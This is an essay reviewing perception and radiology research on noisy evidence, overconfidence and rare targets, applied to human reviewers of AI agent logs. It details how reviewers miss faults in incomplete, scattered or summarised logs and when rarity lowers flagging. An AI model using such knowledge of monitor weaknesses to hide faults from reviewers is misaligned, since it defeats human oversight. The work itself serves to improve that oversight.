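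In the third experiment, people made a choice instead of stating their confidence. On half the trials, they could decline to judge and still have a 75% chance of a reward, so declining was worthwhile whenever they thought they were less than 75% likely to be right. They chose to judge discordant gratings more often than faint ones, although their accuracy on the two was similar when they had to answer.

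In the fourth experiment, people relied on the base rate less for discordant gratings than for faint ones, even when they correctly identified how much the tilts varied. They had to report on some trials whether the variability had been high or low, and they were right on about 76% of those trials. In the fifth experiment, either the contrast or the variability stayed the same throughout each block of trials, so people could learn how hard each condition was. They received feedback on every trial but still relied on the base rate no more for discordant gratings than in the baseline condition.

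It seems unlikely that people looked at only a few of the gratings, another possible explanation, since this would matter more when the gratings disagreed. If they had, they should have done better with four discordant gratings than with eight, but there was no such difference in the sixth experiment. Judging by a model fitted to the first three experiments, 42 of 60 participants used all eight gratings.

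Herce Castañón and colleagues conclude that people are blind to integration noise. They compared people's choices with those of several simulated observers. One accounted for all the noise in its own judgements. A second could not distinguish between levels of variability, so it used an average. A third ignored integration noise, and it matched people's choices best.

A reviewer who ignores a source of noise behaves as though their threshold were fixed when that noise increases. When faults are rare, such a reviewer can make more errors than someone who approves everything without reading it.

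### Rival explanations and contrary results

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume people are unaware of their own noise. They trained 25 copies each of three kinds of image-recognition network on tasks that included judging the average tilt of eight gratings. The networks have no built-in model of their own reliability, yet they gave higher confidence to images with both higher contrast and more variable tilts, even when their accuracy stayed at about 70%.

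Inside the networks, higher contrast moved the evidence for the two answers further apart, and more variability made the evidence for each answer more spread out. With both changes together, accuracy stayed the same but more images produced extreme evidence, which the networks turned into high confidence. The 2019 study's comparison between faint and discordant gratings also combined these changes, because the discordant gratings had higher contrast.

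The same mechanism could explain why people rely less on the base rate. Suppose the evidence for the two answers is 1 unit apart with a noise of 1 for faint gratings, and 2 units apart with a noise of 2 for discordant ones, so d′ is 1 for both. If a person responds to the cue by moving their threshold half a unit, c changes by 0.5 for faint gratings but only 0.25 for discordant ones. The same shift affects fewer decisions when the evidence is more spread out. Shekhar and Rahnev report that simulations of this kind reproduced the 2019 results.

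Both explanations hold that people's decision and confidence thresholds fail to keep pace with changes in the spread of the evidence, but they differ on where that spread comes from. Shekhar and Rahnev attribute it to the image itself, and Herce Castañón and colleagues to the person's own thinking. The network results show that the pattern can arise without blindness to one's own noise, but they don't rule out that people have this blindness. The networks also failed to match people on another task, which asked for the average colour of eight patches. When the colours were both more intense and more variable, the networks became more confident, whereas people in earlier studies had become less confident.

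Another experiment with gratings contradicts the finding on confidence more directly. Spence, Dux and Arnold (2016), in *Signal Variability Undermines Confidence in Visual Perception*, also asked people to judge an average tilt, using displays whose tilts varied by 6° to 24° either side of the average. They held accuracy at about 70% throughout, but people were still less confident about the more variable displays. It isn't clear which difference between the experiments explains the opposite results, so we can't assume that conflicting evidence always makes people overconfident.

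People can also judge the quality of evidence fairly well in some settings. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) showed observers two noisy images and let them choose which one to identify. The images had the same contrast, but chance patterns in the noise made one more ambiguous. Observers tended to choose the clearer image, and did so more reliably when the difference was larger. This is consistent with the 2019 study, where people could often tell that the gratings varied but didn't adjust their decisions to match. A reviewer might likewise recognise that a log is confusing but still judge it as if it were clear.

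The result for faint gratings, that people rely more on the base rate when evidence is weak, doesn't always hold either. Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2023), in *Bayesian and Discriminative Models for Active Visual Perception across Saccades*, asked people whether a blob of light had jumped while their eyes were moving towards it. The colour of a cross on the screen told them whether a jump was likely or unlikely. The experimenters then blurred the blob. The difference in threshold (c) between the two colours shrank from 0.54 with moderate blur to 0.21 with heavy blur, whereas greater reliance on the base rate would have increased it. Other participants used a continuous scale to mark where the blob had landed, and they did rely more on their expectations as the blur increased.

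One objection is that jumps occurred on half of the blurred trials whatever the colour, so people may have learned to ignore the colour when the blob was blurred. Subramanian and colleagues checked this with two monkeys, for which the colours remained accurate at every level of blur, and found the same decline. They suggest that people and monkeys learn a direct rule for the yes-or-no answer instead of weighing probabilities. Flagging or approving an output is also a yes-or-no choice, so asking reviewers for the probability of a fault might help them use the base rate better, although the blob experiment differs too much from reviewing to establish that.

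### Judging that nothing is wrong

Flagging and approving rest on different kinds of evidence. A reviewer who flags the invoice request can point to the raw rows in the attachment, while one who approves a request can usually say only that they looked and found no problem. According to *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, people infer that something is absent because they expect they would have detected it if it were there.

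Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, illustrates this with someone shopping for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. They then wonder whether their nose is working, so they sniff a mandarin. Smelling the mandarin gives them no information about whether the shop has durians, but it makes them more certain that there are none. A reviewer could similarly search the log for a step they know took place. If they can't find it, failing to find a suspicious step is only weak evidence that none occurred.

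A clean log should reassure a reviewer more if it would have been likely to show a fault. Suppose 10% of tasks contain a fault and sound tasks never look suspicious. If the log would show 90% of faults, finding nothing reduces the chance of a fault to about 1%. If it would show only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. The clean log looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing what the log leaves out.

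In experiments with barely visible targets, people are slower to answer "absent" than "present", and less confident even when they are right. Mazor notes that this gap shrinks or reverses when experimenters cause misses by distracting people instead of degrading the image. One explanation is that people can sense when their attention has lapsed but not when the image contains too little information. Mazor simulated this with a target whose strength varied from trial to trial. Simulated observers who knew how strong a target would look on each trial could adjust their threshold, and they were as confident about absence as about presence. Those who didn't know had to use a single threshold, and their confidence in "absent" was lower and less informative.

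If that explanation is right, reviewers may notice when they have skimmed a log but not when the log itself is incomplete. The explanation also fits Denison and colleagues' finding that people adjust for inattention.

People's beliefs about what they would have noticed affect their judgements, and those beliefs can be wrong. Mazor describes a memory experiment in which Strack and colleagues led some people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones. These people became more likely to say that a common word had not been on the list they had studied, apparently because they thought they would have remembered it. A reviewer who believes that a log records everything may approve more readily for the same reason, whether or not the belief is true. People can also underestimate what they would notice. A backwards N stands out immediately among normal Ns, but people looking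 for one still search slowly before they conclude that it isn't there.

*The illusory perception of occluded space as empty* (Forster, Hazenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an illusion in which the space behind an object looks empty even though the object could be hiding something. Magicians may exploit this when they make a coin seem to vanish. A log that skips steps without marking the gap might similarly give a reviewer the impression that nothing happened in between, but extending the illusion from vision to text is speculative.

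### Whether a long log is more like faint or discordant gratings

A long agent log seems to resemble the discordant gratings more than the faint ones. As in the invoice case, each entry is usually easy to read but hard to combine with dozens of others, some reassuring and some not. If the resemblance holds, reviewers of long logs would make more mistakes without feeling less sure. They would give too little weight to how common faults are and seldom say that they couldn't tell.

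This is a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Participants in the 2019 study averaged eight gratings that all counted equally, whereas a log may contain two decisive entries among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Most participants seem to have used every grating, but people reviewing logs often skip parts. The gratings also appeared for less than a fifth of a second, while a log can take an hour to read. Participants were less confident when they answered slowly, so a long log might make reviewers more cautious just because of the time it takes. The conflicting results on confidence are another reason for doubt.

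An experiment could test the hypothesis by making logs of the same agent tasks hard to review in two ways. One version of each log would keep the decisive entries together but garble some of the text. The other would leave every entry readable but scatter the decisive ones among entries that supported different conclusions. The experimenters would adjust the garbling and scattering in a pilot until reviewers had the same d′ for both versions. They would also include an easy version for comparison.

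Before each batch, the experimenters would tell reviewers whether 25% or 75% of its logs contained a fault, and the stated rate would have to be accurate. Missing a fault and flagging a sound log would carry the same penalty. For each log, reviewers would flag or approve it and state the probability that it contained a fault. In some batches, they could also take a fixed payment instead of judging a log. The experimenters would record reading times and which entries each reviewer opened, to distinguish reviewers who read the evidence but failed to combine it from those who didn't read it.

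The hypothesis predicts that the threshold, c, would differ more between the two base rates for garbled logs than for easy ones, but no more for scattered logs than for easy ones. Reviewers would also be overconfident with scattered logs, and would less often decline to judge them than garbled ones. The comparison with discordant gratings would be wrong if reviewers relied on the base rate equally for both kinds of degraded log and were equally willing to decline.

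Another group could see a summary of their own hit and false-alarm rates for each version before continuing. In the 2019 study, learning the right answer after every trial didn't solve the problem, but a summary would show reviewers directly how much worse they do on scattered logs. If they then relied more on the base rate for those logs, it would mean they hadn't done so before because they didn't know how unreliable their judgements were. If they still didn't rely on it more, an organisation would have to make the logs easier to combine or set the threshold for its reviewers.

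## What poorer images do to radiologists' readings

Radiologists resemble reviewers of AI output more closely than people who glimpse striped patches do. They are trained, they can usually take their time, and they search complicated evidence for something harmful that may not be there. Researchers also have a practical reason to test radiologists on poor images. X-rays carry a small risk of causing cancer, so hospitals want to use as little radiation as possible, but a lower dose makes the image noisier, as Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

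### How a reader study works

To test how image quality affects readings, experimenters show each radiologist a good and a degraded version of every case, using cases with known answers and keeping everything else the same. Both versions are read by the same radiologists and show the same patients, so a difference in the readings can't come from easier cases or more cautious readers.

*Prospective Evaluation of Reduced Dose Computed Tomography* (Pooler, Lubner and colleagues, 2016) was such a study, with 70 cancer patients. Each had two CT scans of the liver within one breath-hold, the second with 64% less radiation on average. (CT computes cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements.) Three readers, from a senior trainee to a radiologist with more than 15 years' experience, looked for metastases (tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere). They read the versions of each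 patient's scan at least a week apart and were not told which was which. Two other radiologists established the truth from medical records and from earlier and later scans, which averaged nearly ten per patient. Nineteen patients had metastases.

The readers rated each lesion, or abnormal spot, from 1 (definitely benign) to 5 (definitely malignant). A rating of 3 ("malignancy not excluded") or above counted as a flag. The area under the ROC curve, calculated from such ratings, doesn't depend on which rating a reader requires before flagging a lesion, so it can't show whether the reader has become more willing to flag. Detecting that change also requires hit and false-alarm rates.

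Scanning people twice exposes them to extra radiation, so many experimenters add artificial noise to ordinary images instead. Fletcher, Yu and colleagues did this to simulate lower-dose liver scans in *Observer performance in the detection and classification of malignant hepatic nodules*. This method guarantees that both versions show the same anatomy, but the results depend on how closely the artificial noise resembles real noise.

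### Liver scans at about a third of the dose

Software reconstructs CT images from the scanner's measurements. Pooler and colleagues reconstructed the low-dose scans in three ways: with the standard method they used for full-dose scans, with light noise reduction, and with a more elaborate method that smooths the image heavily. The table combines the three readers' results. The last two columns were calculated from the published counts.

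| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | ROC area | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose, standard method | 91% | 22% | 0.896 | 2.12 | −0.30 |
| Low dose, standard method | 79% | 25% | 0.834 | 1.48 | −0.06 |
| Low dose, light noise reduction | 84% | 25% | 0.858 | 1.68 | −0.16 |
| Low dose, heavy smoothing | 84% | 32% | 0.854 | 1.47 | −0.27 |

Discrimination, measured by ROC area, fell in all three low-dose versions. The drop was statistically significant for the standard method and heavy smoothing, but not quite for light noise reduction (P = 0.052).

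It is harder to tell whether the readers also changed how readily they flagged lesions. With the standard method, hits fell from 52 to 45 at the lower dose, while false alarms rose only from 34 to 38. Readers with a fixed threshold would produce roughly this pattern if the lower dose had removed signal. But a lower dose adds noise to the image, and if that noise carried through to the readers' impressions, the false-alarm rate would have risen to about 30% with a fixed threshold. The published figures fit two explanations. The readers may have responded to the noisier images by requiring stronger apparent evidence before flagging a lesion, or the noise may have hidden faint lesions without making healthy liver look more suspicious.

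With heavy smoothing, hits fell and false alarms rose. A fixed threshold under added noise would give a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, close to the readers' actual rates. This doesn't prove that their threshold stayed the same, because other combinations of threshold, noise and signal also fit the results.

Pooling also hides differences between readers, so an average criterion may not describe any of them. At full dose, one reader flagged 23 of the 51 patients without metastases, while the other two flagged 5 and 6. With light noise reduction, the first reader's false alarms fell to 17 and the others' rose to 10 and 11, so the total only rose from 34 to 38. The first reader's d′ stayed at about 1.7 while their c rose from −0.75 to −0.41, which looks like a change of criterion alone. The other two lost discrimination, and their criteria stayed near zero. Chance could account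 for much of this, because with only 19 diseased patients, a single hit changes a reader's hit rate by five percentage points.

The readers noticed that the evidence was worse. When they correctly declared a patient free of metastases, their average confidence was 2.70 out of 3 at full dose, 1.98 with the standard method or light noise reduction, and 1.62 with heavy smoothing. Their confidence in the metastases they found hardly changed, at 2.89 with full dose and 2.77 to 2.87 with the poorer images. This fits Mazor's account of absence, in which finding nothing reassures people only if they expect they would have seen a target. It also suggests that grainy scans affect people more like faint gratings, which made them cautious, than like discordant gratings, which left them overconfident.

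### Why small lesions go first

Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, tested a newer way to remove noise from low-dose scans, using a neural network trained on high- and low-dose images. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases at full dose, 54% dose and 36% dose. They reconstructed every scan twice, once with the network and once with an older noise-reduction method. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, marked the lesions. A lesion counted as found if at least one radiologist thought it at least moderately likely to be real.

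| Lesion size | Found at full dose, older method | Found at 36% dose, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 mm (115 lesions) | 90% | 87% |
| Over 5 and up to 10 mm (169 lesions) | 84% | 53% |
| 5 mm or less (64 lesions) | 67% | 25% |

The readers made 25 false marks in the first condition and 20 in the second. If a stricter threshold were the only reason for the missed lesions, false marks would probably have dropped much more, so discrimination must have fallen. It is impossible to tell whether the readers' readiness to flag also changed. The false marks can't be converted to a rate, because nobody can count the healthy spots a reader might have marked. The paper's "specificity" measures only how well readers classified the 51 benign lesions, and the paper reports neither an ROC area nor average confidence.

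The reduced-dose scans also came slightly later, when the injected dye had begun to fade from the liver, which could explain part of the loss. The fading can't easily explain the difference between the two lower doses, because the experimenters varied their order and the livers were almost equally bright at both. With the neural network, the readers found 227 of the 348 lesions at the medium dose and 205 at the lowest.

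When large and small lesions lose the same proportion of their signal, readers can still detect most of the large ones because those were more visible than they needed to be. Suppose the average large lesion lies 6 standard deviations of noise above healthy tissue, the average small one lies 2 above it, and the reader flags anything above 1.5. The reader catches practically all the large lesions and 69% of the small ones. If the image degrades so that both distances halve, and the reader's false-alarm rate stays the same, they still catch 93% of the large lesions but only 31% of the small ones.

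In *Dose dependence of mass and microcalcification detection in digital mammography* (2007), Ruschin, Timberg and colleagues had four radiologists search breast X-rays for simulated tumours (masses) and, separately, for clusters of tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. Each set had 40 images with lesions and 50 without. The scores below measure how well the radiologists' ratings separated lesions from false marks, with 1 as a perfect score.

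| Simulated dose | Calcium deposits | Masses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The deposits were easier to detect than the masses at full dose but much harder at 30%, and the decline for masses was not statistically significant. Deposits are bright but tiny, and *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation* points out that noise or blur can easily hide something so small. A mass covers a wide area, so noise hides it less. The first faults to disappear from a degraded record may therefore be ones that reviewers catch easily in a good one, if catching them depends on fine detail.

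Both the type of detector and the dose affect readings. In *Dependence of detectability of microcalcification clusters on quality of mammography images*, Warren, Mackenzie and colleagues (2011) inserted clusters of calcium deposits, most of them subtle, into half of 162 normal breast images. Seven experienced observers marked suspicious areas and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. When the researchers altered the images to look as if they came from a different type of detector at the same dose, the ROC area fell from 0.91 to 0.79. If the observers' suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for images with and without clusters, d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.1.

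The fuller report of the experiment, *Effect of image quality on calcification detection in digital mammography* (2012), also compares the detectors at a fixed rate of one false mark per ten images. At that rate, observers found 30% fewer clusters with the poorer detector. Fixing the rate removes the effect of the observers' thresholds, so this is a loss of discrimination, but it also means the figure can't be used to tell whether they became more or less ready to flag clusters. Most of the image types in the experiment, including the poorer detector at full dose, passed the European technical standard for image quality. An organisation that sets a minimum standard for its logs could likewise approve logs in which people miss many faults, if it never checks how many they find in logs that only just pass.

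### Cleaner images without more information

In the study by Njølstad and colleagues, the neural network made the images look much better, cutting measured noise by 40% on average. Its low-dose images had less noise than full-dose images from the older method (8.8 units against 11.2). The contrast between liver and muscle, relative to the noise, also improved. But readers found only 59% of the lesions in those low-dose images, compared with 83% in the noisier full-dose ones. At any given dose, readers found about the same number of lesions with either method.

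Noise-reduction software has to separate random variations in brightness from anatomy. A small, faint lesion in a low-dose scan may stand out no more than the random speckle, so the software can smooth away both. A trained network uses general patterns in how livers look, but it can't recover what the scanner failed to measure in a particular liver.

Software can also turn noise into what looks like a lesion. In the study by Pooler and colleagues, readers reported 32 false lesions in the heavily smoothed images and 14 at full dose. The extra ones were mostly small, averaging 9 mm across compared with 18 mm at full dose. Some persisted from one slice of the scan to the next, as a real lesion would. Pooler and colleagues suspect that the software gave smooth edges to slightly dark patches of liver. The readers flagged these spots with low confidence, averaging 1.69 out of 3.

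If information is missing from an image, software should also do worse at reading it. *Comparison of Calcification Cluster Detection by CAD and Human Observers* (2014) tested detection software and people on mammograms of varying quality and found that poor quality affected both to a similar extent. At the lowest quality, the software scored 0.62 and the people 0.55, but the difference was not significant.

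Removing noise can still help when the image contains information that people fail to use. Brandão, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography*, used a detailed physical model of the detector's noise to make ordinary mammograms resemble ones taken at twice the dose. Six radiologists picked which of four patches of breast tissue contained a simulated cluster of calcium deposits. They were right 78.3% of the time with the original images and 84.3% with the restored ones. Because they had to choose one patch every time, their readiness to flag could not affect the results, so the improvement is good evidence that they discriminated better. The experimenters had made the clusters moderately hard for each radiologist to find, and the benefit may be smaller for lesions that are obvious or almost invisible.

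Results for CT are mixed. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* used phantoms, which are artificial models of the body, and found that cutting the radiation dose to the lowest level harmed detection with the standard reconstruction but had no consistent effect after noise reduction. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* reports a benefit in 121 real patients, whose metastases two readers counted under each method. Readers may count more because they distinguish metastases better or because they flag more freely, so a third radiologist checked the cases in which both readers had counted more with one method than with another. By contrast, *Detection of colorectal hepatic metastases*, with 52 patients, found that even a modest dose cut impaired detection and that noise reduction didn't make up for it. The phantom results seem the least relevant to a hospital,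 because most of what fooled readers in the study by Njølstad and colleagues was real anatomy, such as blood vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat.

Radiologists' opinions of an image are a poor guide to how well they can read it. In a pilot study that Wolfe describes, radiologists rated simulated low-dose head scans. Their ratings fell smoothly as the dose went down, but their ability to detect strokes stayed good at first and then dropped abruptly. They performed well on some images they had called unacceptable.

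### Failing to look and failing to recognise

A miss can occur because the reader never looked at the lesion or because they looked and passed over it. Eye-tracking equipment can separate the two. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe an early study by Kundel and Nodine of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small round growths. Kundel and Nodine sorted the errors into three types:

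| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never settled on the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Settled on or near it for less than 0.6 seconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Stayed for longer, but the reader did not report it | About 45% |

In around 70% of the errors, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. The distinction between recognition and decision errors is less certain, because it assumes that a long look means the radiologist saw the spot as a possible nodule, when a radiologist can also stare at a spot because it is confusing. Wolfe cites later work on bone, breast and lung images in which the three types of error were about equally common.

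Lowering the threshold for reporting would prevent only some of these misses. A reader who is told to flag more freely may report a nodule they had noticed and dismissed, but not one they never looked at. Poor images could plausibly increase all three types of miss, since a faint lesion is both less likely to draw the eye and harder to recognise. The liver studies didn't track where readers looked, so they can't show which type increased.

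Search may matter more as the evidence gets longer. Wolfe and colleagues tracked radiologists reading chest CT scans, which can run to hundreds of slices. Some kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling through the whole stack, then moved to another part. Others looked over each slice before moving slowly to the next. There was some evidence that search errors made up a larger share of misses than in single X-rays, perhaps because readers overestimated how much they had covered. A reviewer scrolling through a long agent log has the same difficulty keeping track of what they have covered.

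Readers can also overlook what they aren't searching for. Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into five slices of a chest scan, and only 4 of 24 radiologists looking for nodules reported it. In work by Berbaum and colleagues that the eye-tracking review cites, radiologists who had found one lung nodule could still detect others, but finding the first changed their willingness to report them. A reviewer's threshold for reporting faults might likewise change after they find the first one in a log.

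### From scans to agent logs

Even experts can't recover information that is missing from the evidence. Two radiologists with over 20 years' experience each still missed three-quarters of the smallest lesions at the lowest dose, and a second reader helped less as the images got worse. With the older noise-reduction method, the second reader found 39% of the lesions the first had missed when both read full-dose images. At the lowest dose, that fell to 15%, so both readers missed most of the same lesions. Similarly, if an approval screen leaves out where an attachment came from, a more experienced reviewer, or a second reviewer who sees the same screen, is unlikely to discover that the attachment contains raw invoice rows.

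Expertise helps people decide where to look. In one study that Brunyé and colleagues cite, novice pathologists went back to eye-catching but irrelevant parts of an image nearly three times as often as experts did. An experienced reviewer may therefore have an advantage with a long but complete log, and much less of one with a short summary that omits the decisive step.

A test of whether reviewers can work from summaries should include faults that depend on small details. If it includes only blatant faults, summaries might seem nearly as good as full logs, just as low-dose CT images seemed nearly as good as full-dose ones for lesions over 10 mm. The test should also measure how many faults reviewers find and how often they flag sound work, rather than which version they prefer. A summary that is easier to read than the log might omit the one line that matters or make an innocent step look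 suspicious. We can't infer from CT scans how often either would happen.

The comparison with radiologists is weakest on how reviewers learn that their evidence is poor. Grain is visible all over a low-dose scan, and the radiologists became less confident when they saw it, but a log with missing steps can look complete. Radiologists also know what a whole liver should look like, while a reviewer may not know how many steps a task should have taken. X-ray noise is random, and experimenters can measure and set its level, whereas a log's gaps depend on its design and on what the agent did. Reviewers of AI output may therefore lose as much information as these radiologists did without becoming more cautious.

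## Rare faults, feedback and the reviewer's threshold

A reviewer's threshold can move even when the quality of the evidence stays the same. One cause is a change in the base rate. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when one appeared in 10%, and 30% when one appeared in 1%. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

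Some rise in misses is sensible when targets are rare, because the ideal threshold for flagging is then higher. But a missed weapon or data leak usually does far more harm than a needless check, and people may become reluctant to flag rare things regardless of how much harm a miss would do.

Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often any target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. A reviewer might likewise find something wrong with one agent request in twenty but see a leak like the one in the invoice case only once in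 several thousand.

### Radiologists in practice and in the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether rarity affects specialists doing their real work. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, half with cancer, into the ordinary caseload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. The values of d′ and c in the table follow from the published error rates.

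| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| In the laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The radiologists were more reluctant to flag cases in practice than in the laboratory. Their d′ was also lower in practice, but with only 50 cases of each kind, chance could explain that difference. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant either. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in practice, so the extra misses were not all due to invisible tumours.

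Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for patients who seem real. But false alarms did less harm in the laboratory, where a flag did not send a healthy woman for more tests, so radiologists had a reason to flag more scans there however common cancer was. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women they screened had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

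Evans and colleagues report that an earlier laboratory study, by Gur and colleagues in 2003, varied prevalence and found no change in the area under the ROC curve. This is evidence against the idea that rarity makes radiologists worse at telling diseased from healthy cases. It may not contradict the findings above, because the area doesn't depend on the threshold and so doesn't show whether radiologists flag cases less readily. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the threshold had moved.

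### When to flag and when to stop looking

A person searching for something decides whether each item they look at is a target and when to give up (the "quitting threshold"). In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) propose that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call an item a target and also stop searching sooner. In the experiments, people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to find a target did not.

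Eye movements support the idea that people stop searching sooner. Kunar cites work by Rich and colleagues, who found that people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare and more often failed to look at the target at all. In the terms Kundel and Nodine used for radiologists, stopping early causes search errors and demanding more evidence causes decision errors.

Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't distinguish a reviewer who has raised their threshold from one who has read less of the evidence. Suppose each log has 100 entries, and a faulty log has one bad entry. A reviewer has a 90% chance of flagging the bad entry if they read it, and a 0.2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound entry they read. If they read the whole log, they flag 92% of faulty logs and 18% of sound ones. If they read only half, they flag 50% of faulty logs and 10% of sound ones. Their d′ drops from 2.3 to 1.3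 and their c rises from −0.24 to 0.65, although they judge each entry by the same standard as before. An employer who saw only the higher c might tell this reviewer to flag more freely, but the reviewer would still leave half the entries unread.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that missed errors only because it had not checked the figures against their sources. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs that were presented as another model's drafts. Each brief contained nine figures and either no error or one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source lines one at a time. Its prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error that got through, so checking every line was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

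The reviewer checked more when its prompt gave a higher error rate. With an accurate stated rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained errors when the true rate was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified reduced the share of briefs with a wrong figure only to 17.5%.

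The reviewer read the error rate in its prompt instead of learning it from experience, and it was following the costs it had been given, so this result does not demonstrate the low-prevalence effect in AI. But telling a reviewer, human or AI, that an agent is reliable also tells them how hard to look. If the claim is out of date, the reviewer may stop before reaching the evidence that would correct it.

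Other explanations of the human effect involve neither threshold. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and do so before they can stop themselves. Kunar points out that people still miss rare targets more often after experimenters remove such slips. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than instructions to flag freely.

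### How large the shift is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison is between people's performance when targets appeared on 1–30% of trials and their performance when targets appeared on 40–60%. It expresses every difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

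People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one. For d′, g was only 0.13, and its interval of −0.11 to 0.37 includes zero. Rarity therefore seems to change people's threshold far more than their discrimination. The criterion shift grew by about 0.54 for every extra ten percentage points between the two prevalence rates. It did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without a time limit.

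The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues calculate that g in a new study could fall anywhere from −3.50 to −0.10. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, so the true average may be closer to zero than −1.80. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the necessary data weren't available.

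The usual correction for perfect scores may also exaggerate the shift. Where Caruso and colleagues worked from raw data, they replaced zero errors with half an error. When targets are rare, half an error is a larger share of the target trials and a smaller share of the empty ones. Someone who made no mistakes in 200 trials would get a c of 0 if half the trials contained targets, but 0.41 if a tenth did. The correction probably explains only part of the pooled result, since people in these experiments missed many rare targets, but it is a reason to report raw error rates alongside c.

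The shift was larger, by 0.97 on average (0.08 to 1.86), in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence. The interval nearly reaches zero, and the result was one of two significant ones among 24 regressions, when chance alone would probably produce about one. Studies with and without feedback may also differ in other ways. However, Caruso and colleagues had predicted the result, and experiments that varied feedback directly also suggest that it increases the shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of giving people a summary after each block of trials, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

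Feedback could make people more reluctant to report a target by teaching them how rare targets are. When almost every trial has no target, someone who answers "absent" is repeatedly told they were right. Many laboratory experiments give this feedback, so they may overstate the reluctance in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

### When rarity makes people flag more

People who get no feedback sometimes shift their threshold the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they began to make blue dots rarer for some participants, who then started to call dots blue that they would earlier have called "not blue". Levari and colleagues use "prevalence-induced concept change" to mean that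 a concept expands as examples of it become rare.

The effect persisted when the experimenters told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they also paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

In one version of the experiment, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies, which ranged from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This version is closer to reviewing AI output, where a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent went beyond its instructions, often without a sharp line between what is allowed and what isn't.

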